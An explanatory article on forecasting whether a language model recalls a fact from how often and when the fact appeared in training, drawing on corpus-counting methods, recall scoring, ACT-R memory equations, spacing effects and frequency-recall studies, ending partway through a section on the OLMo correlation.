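# Predicting which facts a language model will recall from its training exposure history

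## What does it mean to predict recall from exposure history?

A large language model learns facts from its training text and can later state many of them without consulting a document. Psychologists have equations that predict whether a person will remember something from how often and how recently they encountered it. Predicting recall from exposure history means trying to do the same for a language model, using a record of when, how often and in what words a fact appeared in training to predict whether the model will be able to state it. Nobody appears to have fitted one of the psychologists' equations in full to a model's recorded exposures, so the evidence comes from partial tests.

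Web text very often mentions France together with its capital, Paris, but hardly ever mentions Palau, an island country in the Pacific, together with its capital, Ngerulmud. Someone who knew only this could guess that a language model will name France's capital correctly, but would hesitate to guess the same for Palau. To turn that guess into a forecast, they would have to count how often each pair appears in the model's training data, decide what counts as a correct answer, and specify whether the forecast is about Palau or about obscure capitals in general.

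### How a model meets a fact

Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Each adjustment is called a training step and uses many stretches of text at once, called a batch. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints with the same question to compare the model's answers at different points in training.

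In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each run lasted 153,300 steps, with 256 stretches of text per step and a checkpoint every 3,650 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 1,000 steps and then declined, so the same sentence could change the weights more early in the run than at the end. The models went through the text once, so a fact stated in only five sentences came up in at most five of the 153,300 steps.

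A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Palau, capital and Ngerulmud. An exposure occurs each time the model trains on text that states the fact. The exposure history records how many exposures there were, at which training steps they occurred, and how the text worded the fact each time. Each pass over the same text adds exposures, which is one reason the number of documents stating a fact can differ from the number of exposures. Recall means that the model produces the object from its weights alone.

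Predicting recall means estimating the probability that a model will recall a fact, given its history of exposure to that fact. Most studies so far use only the number of exposures, but the psychological formulas also need their timing. Base-level activation, the measure of memory strength in the cognitive theory ACT-R, gives less weight to older exposures.

### Counting exposures

No large web corpus comes with a list of the facts it states, so researchers usually rely on the co-occurrence count, which is the number of training documents that contain both a fact's subject and its object. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained these counts from WIMBD, a search tool for very large corpora introduced in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). Because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, a single count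 covers both languages.

Counts of how often two names appear together also depend on the size of the text window. Training often splits long documents, so two names from the same document may never reach the model together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore counted inside the actual training batches of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names, which took 900 processors about a day. Whole-document counts were only a little too high, and the line relating batch counts to document counts had a slope of 0.94. Christoph and colleagues used a much narrower window, the single sentence.

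Even a single sentence can mention two names without stating the fact that connects them. "A rail strike in France left thousands of travellers stuck in Paris" would count as an exposure to the fact that Paris is the capital of France, though a reader couldn't learn that from it.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) give some idea of how common such accidents are. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open collection of educational web pages. For each question in two standard tests, they retrieved up to 100 documents, searched them for the answer string, and had another language model judge whether the passage answered the question. In the test built from Google searches, 73.9% of questions had a string match and 66.2% passed the check. One question that failed the check was about the winner of a college basketball championship. The answer, South Carolina, appeared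 in a report that some other team had lost to South Carolina in October. So about a tenth of the questions with a string match had no real support. A question passes if a single document does, so the share of matching documents that don't answer the question is presumably higher. Because retrieval stopped at 100 documents, these counts also can't distinguish a common fact from a ubiquitous one.

The opposite error is to miss a statement of the fact because it uses other words. Entity linking reduces this error by matching each mention in the text to an entry in a database of people, places and things, which also distinguishes Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) applied it to whole training corpora. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Wikipedia, and added the pages' own hyperlinks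 and a program that works out what words like "he" refer to. In the paper's example, the article on the quarterback Josh Allen says that he led "the team" to the playoffs. The team is the Buffalo Bills, but a search for sentences containing both names would miss this one.

Adding nicknames to an ordinary string search does not fix this, because nicknames are ambiguous. As Gottesman and colleagues retrieved more passages per entity, the precision of their method stayed above 97%, while precision fell to 84% when searching for the exact name and to 27% when searching for all aliases and ignoring capitalization. Better entity linking still does not check whether the text states the relation. The suite treats a fact as a pair of entities in the same chunk of text, so it would still count the rail strike.

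N-gram search matches exact wording. An n-gram is a run of consecutive words, and engines such as *Infini-gram* (2024) can count any run in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 46 terabytes of text and answers short queries in under half a second. A search for "the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" will return almost only true exposures, but it will miss "Ngerulmud, the Palauan capital". *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) is meant to loosen the exact match by adding related keywords. Its demonstration on training data is a qualitative study of a 4.6-trillion-token corpus, which does not establish how accurately it would count facts.

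Researchers can avoid the counting problem by writing the facts themselves. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent events and describe them in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They then trained existing models further on data in which these documents made up about 5% of the samples. They scored only questions that a strong model could not answer without the documents. Inserting facts lets the experimenter control the number, timing and wording of the exposures, but makes the training less realistic. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from the general character of the fiction rather than its individual facts.

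When the training data is secret, researchers can only estimate exposure using rough proxies. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the frequency of a country's name in a mix of web, news and Wikipedia text. This measures how common the country's name is but does not directly measure how often it appeared with the country's capital.

### Scoring recall

The model's answers must also be measured, and the result depends on the choice of test. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.2 and a log-probability of about −1.6.

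One way to score recall is to compare the model's scores for a fixed list of candidate answers. Christoph and colleagues use a test called BEAR, which builds one sentence per candidate ("The capital of Uganda is ...") and takes the highest-scoring sentence as the model's answer. The alternative is free generation, in which the model writes an answer without a list of candidates and someone marks it.

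Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on how recall is tested, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Palau and gives probability 0.5 to Koror, the former capital, 0.3 to Ngerulmud, the current one, and very little to any other single city. If it has to choose from a list of the world's current capitals, it picks Ngerulmud, because Koror is not on the list. If it gives its single most likely answer, it writes Koror and fails. If eight answers are sampled independently from its probabilities, there is a 94% chance that at least one is correct.

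Marking the answers also introduces errors. Some studies check only the first token of the answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" begin with the same token, so they look for the object in the complete output instead. Gu and colleagues marked the same answers both by exact match with the official answer and with a language model as judge. On questions drawn from Wikipedia passages, one of the largest nanochat models scored 16.7% by exact match and 22.8% with the judge.

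*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from recalling it, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the first test, the model saw the original passage, cut off just before the object, and had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as encoded if most of eight sampled answers were right on either task. The second test removed the passage and asked four questions, two for the object and two for the subject. To pass, a model had to answer all four correctly most of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed the second test on 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. For instance, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

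Some of this gap follows from the scoring rules. If a fact had an 80% chance of passing each task or question independently, it would pass at least one of two tasks 96% of the time but all four questions only 41% of the time. The models' trouble with reversed questions is harder to explain this way, because they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when the answers were multiple choice.

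A model reliably recalls a fact if it gives the correct answer across rewordings of the question and repeated samples. This standard is stricter than a single correct answer and closer to what users need, because they don't know which wording will work. Since recall can be tested by either standard, a claim such as "a fact needs 100 exposures" is incomplete unless the test is specified.

### One fact or many?

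Liu and colleagues show that forecasting recall for a group of facts differs from forecasting it for a single fact. They asked OLMo about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Late in training, the probability of correct recall had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of a fact's co-occurrence count. They then tried to predict each fact separately with a simple rule that the model will recall a fact only if its count is above a threshold. With the best threshold for each language, the rule was right for between 60% and 84% of facts.

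For English facts, the rule was right 82% of the time, with a threshold of 108 documents. But the model recalled roughly 80% of those facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate. Only seven of the rule's errors were facts below the threshold that the model recalled. The other 200 or so were facts that met the threshold but that the model failed to recall. Liu and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same facts they used to score it, which slightly inflates the rule's accuracy.

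The two results are compatible because averaging over many facts with similar counts cancels out their other differences, which can leave a very clean trend. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trend for scholarly references. Model size and the topic's frequency in training data together explain 60% of the variation in recall quality across 16 models. This helps identify risky topics, but it does not establish whether a particular reference is real.

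The same average recall rate can also arise in two different ways. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time on facts with 50 exposures. It might answer each fact correctly on seven attempts out of ten, in which case 70% is the correct forecast for every fact and no further information would improve it. Or it might always recall 70% of the facts and never recall the rest. In that case something besides the exposure count affects recall, and a better predictor could identify it. The only way to distinguish these cases is to ask the model about the same fact repeatedly.

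### Models with a known history

Predicting recall from exposure history requires access to the training text, and any analysis involving time also requires knowing the order in which the model saw that text. Ai2 observes that researchers often have only a model's final weights. The models for which they have more are mostly small.

The original *OLMo* (2024) release included the training corpus, Dolma, more than 500 checkpoints, and tools that reproduce the order of the data and show which text the model was trained on at each step. This allowed Merullo and colleagues to rebuild its batches. For GPT-J, an older model trained on the Pile, a public corpus, they had no accurate batches and used totals for the whole corpus instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) extended full release to larger models, and names Marin and Apertus as other projects that publish their data. Its corpus, Dolma 3, holds 5.9 trillion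 tokens, according to Ai2 (2025). The newest set is Olmicro, five small models that Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented on 30 November 2026 as a successor to Pythia, a 2023 suite used in many studies of memorization.

| Models | Parameters (weights) | Training text | What researchers can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma, about 2 trillion tokens | The text of each batch; regular checkpoints |
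| LMEnt | 170 million to 1 billion | English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens, up to six passes | The entities mentioned at each step; checkpoints every 1,000 steps |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3, 5.9 trillion tokens | Data and checkpoints from every stage |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5 trillion tokens, plus two later stages | Training data; 1,707 checkpoints |
| nanochat | 0.6 to 2.2 billion | FineWeb-Edu, 97 million documents | Each document's place in the shuffled corpus |
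| GPT-J | 6 billion | The Pile | Totals for the whole corpus |

LMEnt is the model suite that comes closest to providing a ready-made exposure history. Gottesman and colleagues can trace any entity to the training steps that mention it, and they reshuffle the text on each pass, so the same passage recurs at different intervals. But the models are tiny by current standards, and they are trained on Wikipedia, which is tidier than the web. Outsiders can't reconstruct even the number of times a leading commercial model saw a fact in training.

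## Which equations predict human recall from frequency and recency?

Psychologists who run memory experiments know the complete exposure history, because they choose it. Hermann Ebbinghaus began this kind of work in 1880, with himself as the only subject. He memorized lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. He measured savings, the percentage reduction in work from the first learning to the second. After 20 minutes, savings were 58%. They fell quickly over the next few hours and then more and more slowly, a pattern that psychologists call the forgetting curve.

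A power function describes Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve well. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, fitted his savings with the formula 47.56 × T^(−0.126), where T is the delay in hours. This gives savings of 32% after one day and 21% after 31 days. Each doubling of the delay cuts savings by the same proportion, about 8%, whether the delay goes from one hour to two or from two weeks to four.

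Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists. The results resembled Ebbinghaus's, except that the curve seemed to jump upwards at 24 hours, which no formula based only on elapsed time would predict.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that savings do not depend on how well the person first learned the material. The probability of recall does depend on this initial learning, so a formula for recall has to include the amount of practice as well as the delay.

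### Headlines, parental speech and e-mail

Anderson and Schooler asked why forgetting should follow a power function. They assumed that a mind cannot keep every memory equally ready. Searching for a memory takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the memory turns out to be useful. The best policy is to try memories in order of how likely they are to be needed, and to stop when the expected benefit no longer justifies the effort. If human memory works like this, ease of recall should follow the probability that a memory will be needed. That probability depends on the environment, so researchers can measure it without testing anyone's memory.

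Anderson and Schooler measured how an item's chance of appearing depends on its past appearances. They used three records: words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, words parents said to young children, and the senders of e-mails Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. They took 100 days at a time (or 100 utterances, for the parents) and checked which items came up on the 101st. "Reagan", for instance, appeared in headlines on 52 days out of one set of 100. They pooled all the words that had appeared on the same number of days to estimate how likely such a word was to appear the next day.

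For headlines, a word's chance of appearing on the next day was about equal to the proportion of the last 100 days on which it had appeared. A word that had appeared on 20 of those days had about a 20% chance. For parental speech the chance was 0.76 times the past proportion, and for e-mail it was 0.9 times.

To compare these results with human memory, Anderson and Schooler converted the probabilities to log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2. Log-odds are useful here because they have no upper or lower limit and spread out probabilities that are close to 0 or 1.

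In all three records, the log-odds of another occurrence rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the past count, with slopes between 1.13 and 1.28. This excludes the few items with more than 50 occurrences, which were mostly words like "of". The log-odds also fell in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the time since the last occurrence, with slopes of −0.73 for headlines, −0.77 for parental speech and −0.83 for e-mail. The odds are therefore roughly a power function of the count and of the time, the same shape that Anderson and Schooler found in human learning and forgetting. Their theory predicts only that the shapes match, so the slopes can differ.

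Anderson and Schooler concluded that memory has its form because the environment has the same form, though they allowed that the match could be a coincidence. Their argument does not automatically apply to a language model. They explain the pattern in the headlines with two assumptions: some topics are always more in demand than others, and topics go in and out of fashion. Developers usually shuffle training text, which removes these changes in fashion. A recent occurrence then suggests that a fact is common, but gives no further reason to expect it again soon. If a model does recall facts from recent training steps better, the cause is probably how training changes the weights.

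### The ACT-R equations

ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, expresses these regularities in two equations. The first gives the base-level activation, B, of a memory with n past exposures:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁, t₂, and so on are the ages of the first, second, and later exposures at the time of the test. Each exposure contributes an amount that shrinks as a power function of its age, and the decay parameter d controls how fast it shrinks. B is the natural logarithm of the sum of these contributions.

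The second equation turns activation into a probability of recall, P:

P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − B)/s))

The retrieval threshold, τ, is the activation at which recall succeeds half the time. The noise parameter, s, determines how gradually recall improves around that threshold. When s is close to 0, recall jumps from almost never to almost always as B passes τ. A larger s gives a gentle S-shaped curve.

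Modelers usually set d to 0.5, as Brasoveanu (2015) notes in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*. With that value, each exposure contributes one divided by the square root of its age. Thomson and Lebiere (2026) set s to 0.25 in *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture*. The threshold τ varies with the task, partly because it depends on the unit of time. Switching from seconds to minutes raises every activation by the same amount, so τ has to rise by that amount too.

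Suppose someone met a fact 1, 10 and 100 time units ago. With d = 0.5, the three exposures contribute 1, 0.316 and 0.1. They add up to 1.416, whose logarithm is 0.35. With τ = 0 and s = 0.4, the probability of recall is 0.70.

Without the most recent exposure, the total is 0.416, B falls to −0.88, and the probability of recall drops to 0.10. Removing the oldest exposure instead would barely lower the probability, to 0.67. Both histories contain two exposures, so a simple count would not distinguish them.

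Both the interpretation of these equations and the values of their constants are unsettled. Anderson interprets activation as the log-odds that a memory will be needed. Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, objects that the literature never proves this, and that the definition of the decay rate changes between publications without explanation. When Anderson and Schooler applied an early version of the model to published experiments, they used a decay parameter of 0.125 for one and 1.5 for another. It is safer to treat the equations as a compact formula to fit to data, with constants estimated separately for each kind of learner. The equations also omit ACT-R's term for the cues in the question, which the theory uses to explain the fan effect, the finding that facts sharing a cue are harder to recall.

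### Predictions that can be tested

The recall equation becomes simpler in log-odds:

log-odds of recall = (B − τ)/s

So anything that changes B by a fixed amount also changes the log-odds by a fixed amount. To see what this implies for frequency, suppose that n exposures are evenly spaced over a history of length L. The gap between exposures is L/n, so their ages are L/n, 2L/n, 3L/n and so on, up to L. The sum inside the logarithm is therefore

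(L/n)⁻ᵈ × (1⁻ᵈ + 2⁻ᵈ + … + n⁻ᵈ)

If d is less than 1, an integral gives an approximate value for the second factor, n¹⁻ᵈ/(1 − d). Multiplying this by the first factor leaves n × L⁻ᵈ/(1 − d), and taking the logarithm gives

B ≈ ln(n/(1 − d)) − d ln L

Whitehill adapts this step from Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), who studied how practice speeds up recall. Putting the result into the recall equation gives

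log-odds of recall ≈ (1/s) ln n − (d/s) ln L + a constant

If this equation holds, then among facts with histories of the same length L, the log-odds of recall should rise linearly with ln n, where n is the number of exposures, with slope 1/s. With s = 0.4, doubling the number of exposures would multiply the odds by 5.7, raising a 50% chance of recall to 85%. Among facts with the same number of exposures, the log-odds should fall linearly with ln L, with slope −d/s. With d = 0.5 and the same s, spreading the exposures over twice the time would lower a 50% chance of recall to 30%. Dividing the size of the second slope by the first gives d, so a researcher can estimate the decay parameter without knowing the threshold or the noise.

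The lines should also be parallel, meaning that a given increase in n should add the same amount to the log-odds however long the history is. The same holds if all n exposures happened at about the same time, T units ago, because B is then ln n − d ln T. Anderson and Schooler found that practice and delay had approximately additive effects on these scales in three older experiments with people. In one, subjects saw groups of three consonants between one and eight times and tried to recall them 3 to 27 seconds later. In another, people learned lists of nouns and took a test up to 28 days later.

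The approximation is least accurate when there are few exposures. With d = 0.5, it overstates B by 0.07 for 100 exposures, 0.23 for ten, and 0.69 for one. The full sum is therefore better for testing rare facts.

The formula also suggests when the number of exposures alone is enough to predict recall. If a model goes through shuffled text once, the exposures to every fact are spread over the same stretch of training. The ln L term is then the same for all facts, so differences in recall should depend mainly on ln n. Individual facts would still deviate from this pattern, since a fact with five exposures may by chance have had its last one near the end of training.

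Testing the recency term also requires choosing how to measure time. Even for people, the equations predict too much forgetting if time is measured by the clock. With the usual values, d = 0.5 and s = 0.25, someone who has met a word once and has a 99% chance of recalling it a minute later would have less than one chance in 10,000 of recalling it the next day. In *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, Pavlik and Anderson therefore let time pass more slowly between sessions than within them. In their best fit, an hour away from the experiment counts as about two minutes. Training steps are the obvious unit of time for a language model, but they are not equivalent to one another either, because the learning rate changes during training.

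### The spacing effect

People remember material longer when its repetitions are spread out than when they come one after another. This is called the spacing effect. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) collected 839 assessments of it from 317 experiments.

The basic activation equation gets this wrong. Suppose the last exposure was 100 time units before the test, and the one before it came either 1 unit or 50 units earlier. With d = 0.5, the contributions of the two exposures add up to 0.200 when they are 1 unit apart and 0.182 when they are 50 units apart. The equation always gives the bunched schedule a higher activation, because moving an exposure further into the past reduces its contribution.

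Closely spaced repetitions do lead to better recall when the test follows soon after the last one. In a 1976 experiment by Arthur Glenberg, subjects studied pairs of items twice. They did better on an early test if the two presentations had been close together, but better on a later test if the presentations had been further apart.

Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal in the headlines. For words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days, the odds of another appearance fell quickly with time if the two appearances were less than ten days apart (a slope of −0.49) and more slowly if they were further apart (−0.20). Two headlines in one week may belong to a story that is already over, while two headlines a month apart suggest a recurring subject.

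Pavlik and Anderson (2005), in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, repaired the equation by giving each exposure its own decay rate. The rate depends on how active the memory already was when the exposure happened:

dⱼ = c × exp(Bⱼ) + a

Here Bⱼ is the activation just before exposure j, and a and c are constants. A memory that has never been used has no activation, so the first exposure decays at the minimum rate, a. The next exposure fades quickly if it follows immediately, because activation is still high, and more slowly if it comes after a long gap, when activation is low.

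A small calculation shows how this produces the reversal. Pavlik and Anderson's earlier conference paper estimated a at 0.167 and c at 0.232. With these values, the second exposure's decay rate is 0.40 if it comes 1 time unit after the first, and 0.24 if it comes 1,000 units after. Ten units after the second exposure, the bunched schedule has the higher total, 1.07 against 0.89. At 100,000 units, the spaced schedule has the higher total, 0.21 against 0.16.

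Pavlik and Anderson tested the idea on 40 people learning English translations of Japanese words. In the first session, participants practiced each word up to eight times, with 2, 14 or 98 trials between practices. They returned one or seven days later. Wide spacing hurt performance in the first session but helped it in the second, and the benefit grew with the amount of practice. With five fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variation across 162 average scores, with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. It underestimated the benefit of spacing for words practiced eight times at a spacing of 14 trials. The model also fitted Glenberg's data on recognizing letter groups very closely, but only after Pavlik and Anderson re-estimated three parameters.

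Models can also produce a spacing effect in other ways. Thomson and Lebiere keep the decay rate constant and weight each exposure just enough to bring activation back to a set level shortly afterward, so an exposure adds little when activation is already high. Some older theories instead assume that people associate an item with the situation in which they encounter it, and that spaced repetitions associate it with more situations. Pavlik and Anderson argue that this kind of benefit should appear immediately, but in their experiment the benefit of spacing appeared only after a delay.

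### How well do the equations predict real learners?

The 97% figure is for averages over many people and words. Flashcard apps provide a harder test because they record whether one person remembered one card on one day. Open Spaced Repetition's *SRS Benchmark* compares prediction methods on about 350 million reviews by 9,999 users of the app Anki. Most of the methods learn from a user's earlier reviews and predict the later ones.

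The benchmark reports three scores, including log loss and AUC. Log loss is low when a method gives high probability to what happened. AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen card the user remembered than to one the user forgot. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Fitted parameters | Information used | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | 5 | Times between reviews | 0.403 | 0.52 |
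| User's average recall rate | 0 | None about the card | 0.395 | 0.50 |
| DASH[ACT-R] | 5 | Times and past answers | 0.373 | 0.62 |
| FSRS-7, the newest version of an algorithm made for Anki | 35 | Times and past answers | 0.344 | 0.71 |
| Moving average | 0 | Recent answers | 0.337 | 0.70 |
| RWKV-P, a neural network | 2.8 million | Full review history, answer times, related cards | 0.277 | 0.83 |

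ACT-R does very badly here, even in a version that accounts for spacing. Its log loss is worse than that of a method that gives every card the same probability, and its AUC is barely better than guessing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACT-R, which used only the times between reviews. The methods that do much better also use whether the user got the card right before. *Predicting Recall Probability to Adaptively Prioritize Study* (Mooney, Sun and Bomgardner, 2018) trained a model on about 1.5 million answers from the study app Quizlet and found that past successes and failures were its most useful information. The model's predictions were no better than chance for cards a student had never answered, but improved considerably once the student had answered a card at least twice. A past failure shows that a card is hard for that student, which the timing of reviews cannot show.

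Anki's scheduling also makes the task harder. Schill (2026), in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, points out that review logs contain only the intervals that a scheduling program chose. Such programs typically bring hard cards back sooner than easy ones. If they do this well, a user is about as likely to remember a card after a short interval as after a long one, so timing will seem to have little effect on recall. Pavlik and Anderson assigned words to schedules at random, so their experiment did not have this problem.

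Small models can also predict recall well. Schill's equations have only seven fitted parameters and come within about 1% of FSRS-7 on both log loss and AUC. They track each card's difficulty, which goes up whenever the user fails to recall it. Predictions of this quality are already useful in classrooms. Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014), in *Improving students' long-term knowledge retention through personalized review*, used a memory model to choose review material in a middle-school language course. On an exam after the end of the semester, students retained 16.5% more of this material than of material they had studied in one block, and 10% more than of material reviewed on a spaced schedule that was the same for everyone.

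The flashcard results are a reason for caution about predicting a language model's recall from its exposure history alone. Such a history resembles the input to ACT-R in this benchmark, since it records when each exposure happened but not whether the language model could have recalled the fact at that point. Researchers can get this information by testing the model's recall at successive checkpoints. Shuffled training text also has an advantage over Anki's logs, because no scheduler brings back the facts that the model is about to forget.

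### Power law or exponential?

Under a power law, a memory loses a smaller fraction of its strength in each unit of time as it gets older, whereas under an exponential curve, many people's first guess about forgetting, the fraction stays the same. The difference matters most for old memories. A memory that loses half its strength every day is down to about a thousandth after ten days, while a power law with d = 0.5 leaves about a third of the day-one strength on day ten.

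Ebbinghaus's results look like a power law. If forgetting were exponential, a plot of log savings against delay would be a straight line, but Anderson and Schooler showed that it bends sharply. The evidence Mooney and colleagues cite for power laws includes Rubin and Wenzel's 1996 comparison of retention functions. Pavlik and Anderson acknowledge that other researchers favor exponentials, and they justify their own choice of a power law indirectly, on the grounds that it matches how the need for a memory changes in the environment.

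A serious objection is that averaging can create a power law where none exists. Suppose that half of a set of facts lose 50% of their strength every day and the other half lose 1%. Each fact follows an exact exponential, so its daily percentage loss never changes. But the average strength falls by about 25% on the first day and by only 1% between the tenth day and the eleventh, because the fast-fading facts have practically gone by then. Forgetting therefore appears to slow down.

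With a wider mix of rates, the average can follow a power law almost exactly. If the rates have a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed shape for positive quantities, the average after time t is

(1 + t/k)⁻ᵅ

where α and k describe the distribution of rates. Once t is much larger than k, this is practically a power law with decay parameter α. Schill derives a forgetting curve for flashcards in just this way.

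Studying one person, as Ebbinghaus did, does not remove the problem, because each savings score already combines all the syllables on a list. Large datasets have not settled whether forgetting is exponential or follows a power law either. Duolingo's exponential method has a log loss of 0.469 in the Anki benchmark, much worse than the newer power-law methods, but it also has far fewer parameters. Mooney and colleagues describe their two models as exponential and power law, but the one they call exponential predicts log-odds from the logarithm of elapsed time, which makes the odds a power law of time. Either curve can be a starting point for scheduling reviews. *Optimizing Human Learning* (2017) worked out review schedules under both and tested them on Duolingo data.

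The average curve is enough to forecast how many facts from a large group will be recalled, whatever gives the curve its shape. But if the power law is an average of exponentials, the best forecast for a single fact depends on that fact's own rate of forgetting, which can't be worked out from the exposure times alone. Measuring that rate requires testing the same fact several times as it ages. This is difficult with people because every test is also practice, but questioning a checkpoint does not change the model's weights.

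## How closely does recall follow frequency in real training data?

If the ACT-R equations apply to a model that reads shuffled text once, the log-odds of recall should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Studies of natural training data can test part of this prediction, and they confirm that models recall common facts more often than rare ones. But frequency predicts recall of single facts much less well than the best-known correlation suggests, and the shape of the curve is still uncertain.

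### Early evidence from trivia questions

One of the first large studies was *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer. They then grouped questions with similar counts. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose in a similar way for other models and on a second set of questions.

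The counts were rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To check this, the researchers looked at how well people answered the same kind of question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so the questions about rare facts were not unusually confusing. But these people could read the answers in the text, so the comparison does not show that rare facts are equally easy to remember.

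A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence that exposure causes recall. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document from the corpus, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly gotten wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training overall, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell mainly on the common facts.

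The experiment removed all of a question's matching documents at once, so it shows that the documents matter, but not how much recall would fall if a fact had 100 exposures instead of 1,000.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of later work, attribute the frequency effect to how models are trained. On average, a fact's total contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often it appears. A rare fact contributes only occasionally, and updates from more common text can overwrite its effect.

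### Single questions and better counts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used a measure of frequency that is easier to collect, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 relations, many with obscure subjects, and tested ten models on it. For almost every relation, the models did better on popular subjects. But the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's popularity and whether the model answered correctly was about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3.

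Correlations this low are compatible with a strong trend. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 25% to 55%, as it roughly did for BLOOM, and the questions are evenly spread across the logarithms of the counts over that range. The correlation for single questions would be only about 0.18, because each answer is either right or wrong and most of that variation is unrelated to the count. Averaging the same questions in large groups with similar counts would bring the correlation close to 1.

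Some relations showed no trend. Models were good at naming the country of even obscure subjects, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that they often guessed from clues in the subject's name. For relations with few possible answers, models also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a color. A correct answer is therefore not always evidence that the model learned the fact.

Gottesman and colleagues compared five predictors of accuracy for their largest LMEnt model. The number of text chunks containing both the subject and the answer was the best predictor, ahead of the separate counts for the subject and the answer and the page views for each. The same was true of three models from other developers. This fits an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that the separate counts no longer correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer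 than five times.

Newer and larger models still show the frequency effect in most tests. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, and 37 of the models did better on topics with more published work. The typical rank correlation was 0.55. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, had a correlation of almost zero, but it still scored only 0.43 out of 1 on the rarest topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 published works), compared with 0.90 on climate change.

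*Memory vs. Context?* tested models by giving them a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital. Of the 31 models, 17 were clearly more likely to favor the true answer for frequently mentioned countries. Frequency made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Qwen3's developers reportedly trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which may have included even the rarer countries often enough for frequency to stop mattering. The paper's word-frequency measure may also be a poor match for Qwen3's training data. The experiment tests whether a model keeps to the true answer after reading a false one, which is different from recalling it when asked directly.

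### What the correlation of 0.93 means

Liu and colleagues measured the 0.93 correlation for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at step 400,000, after about 1.7 trillion training tokens. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but had reached 0.95 by step 30,000. English accuracy was about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly improved after that.

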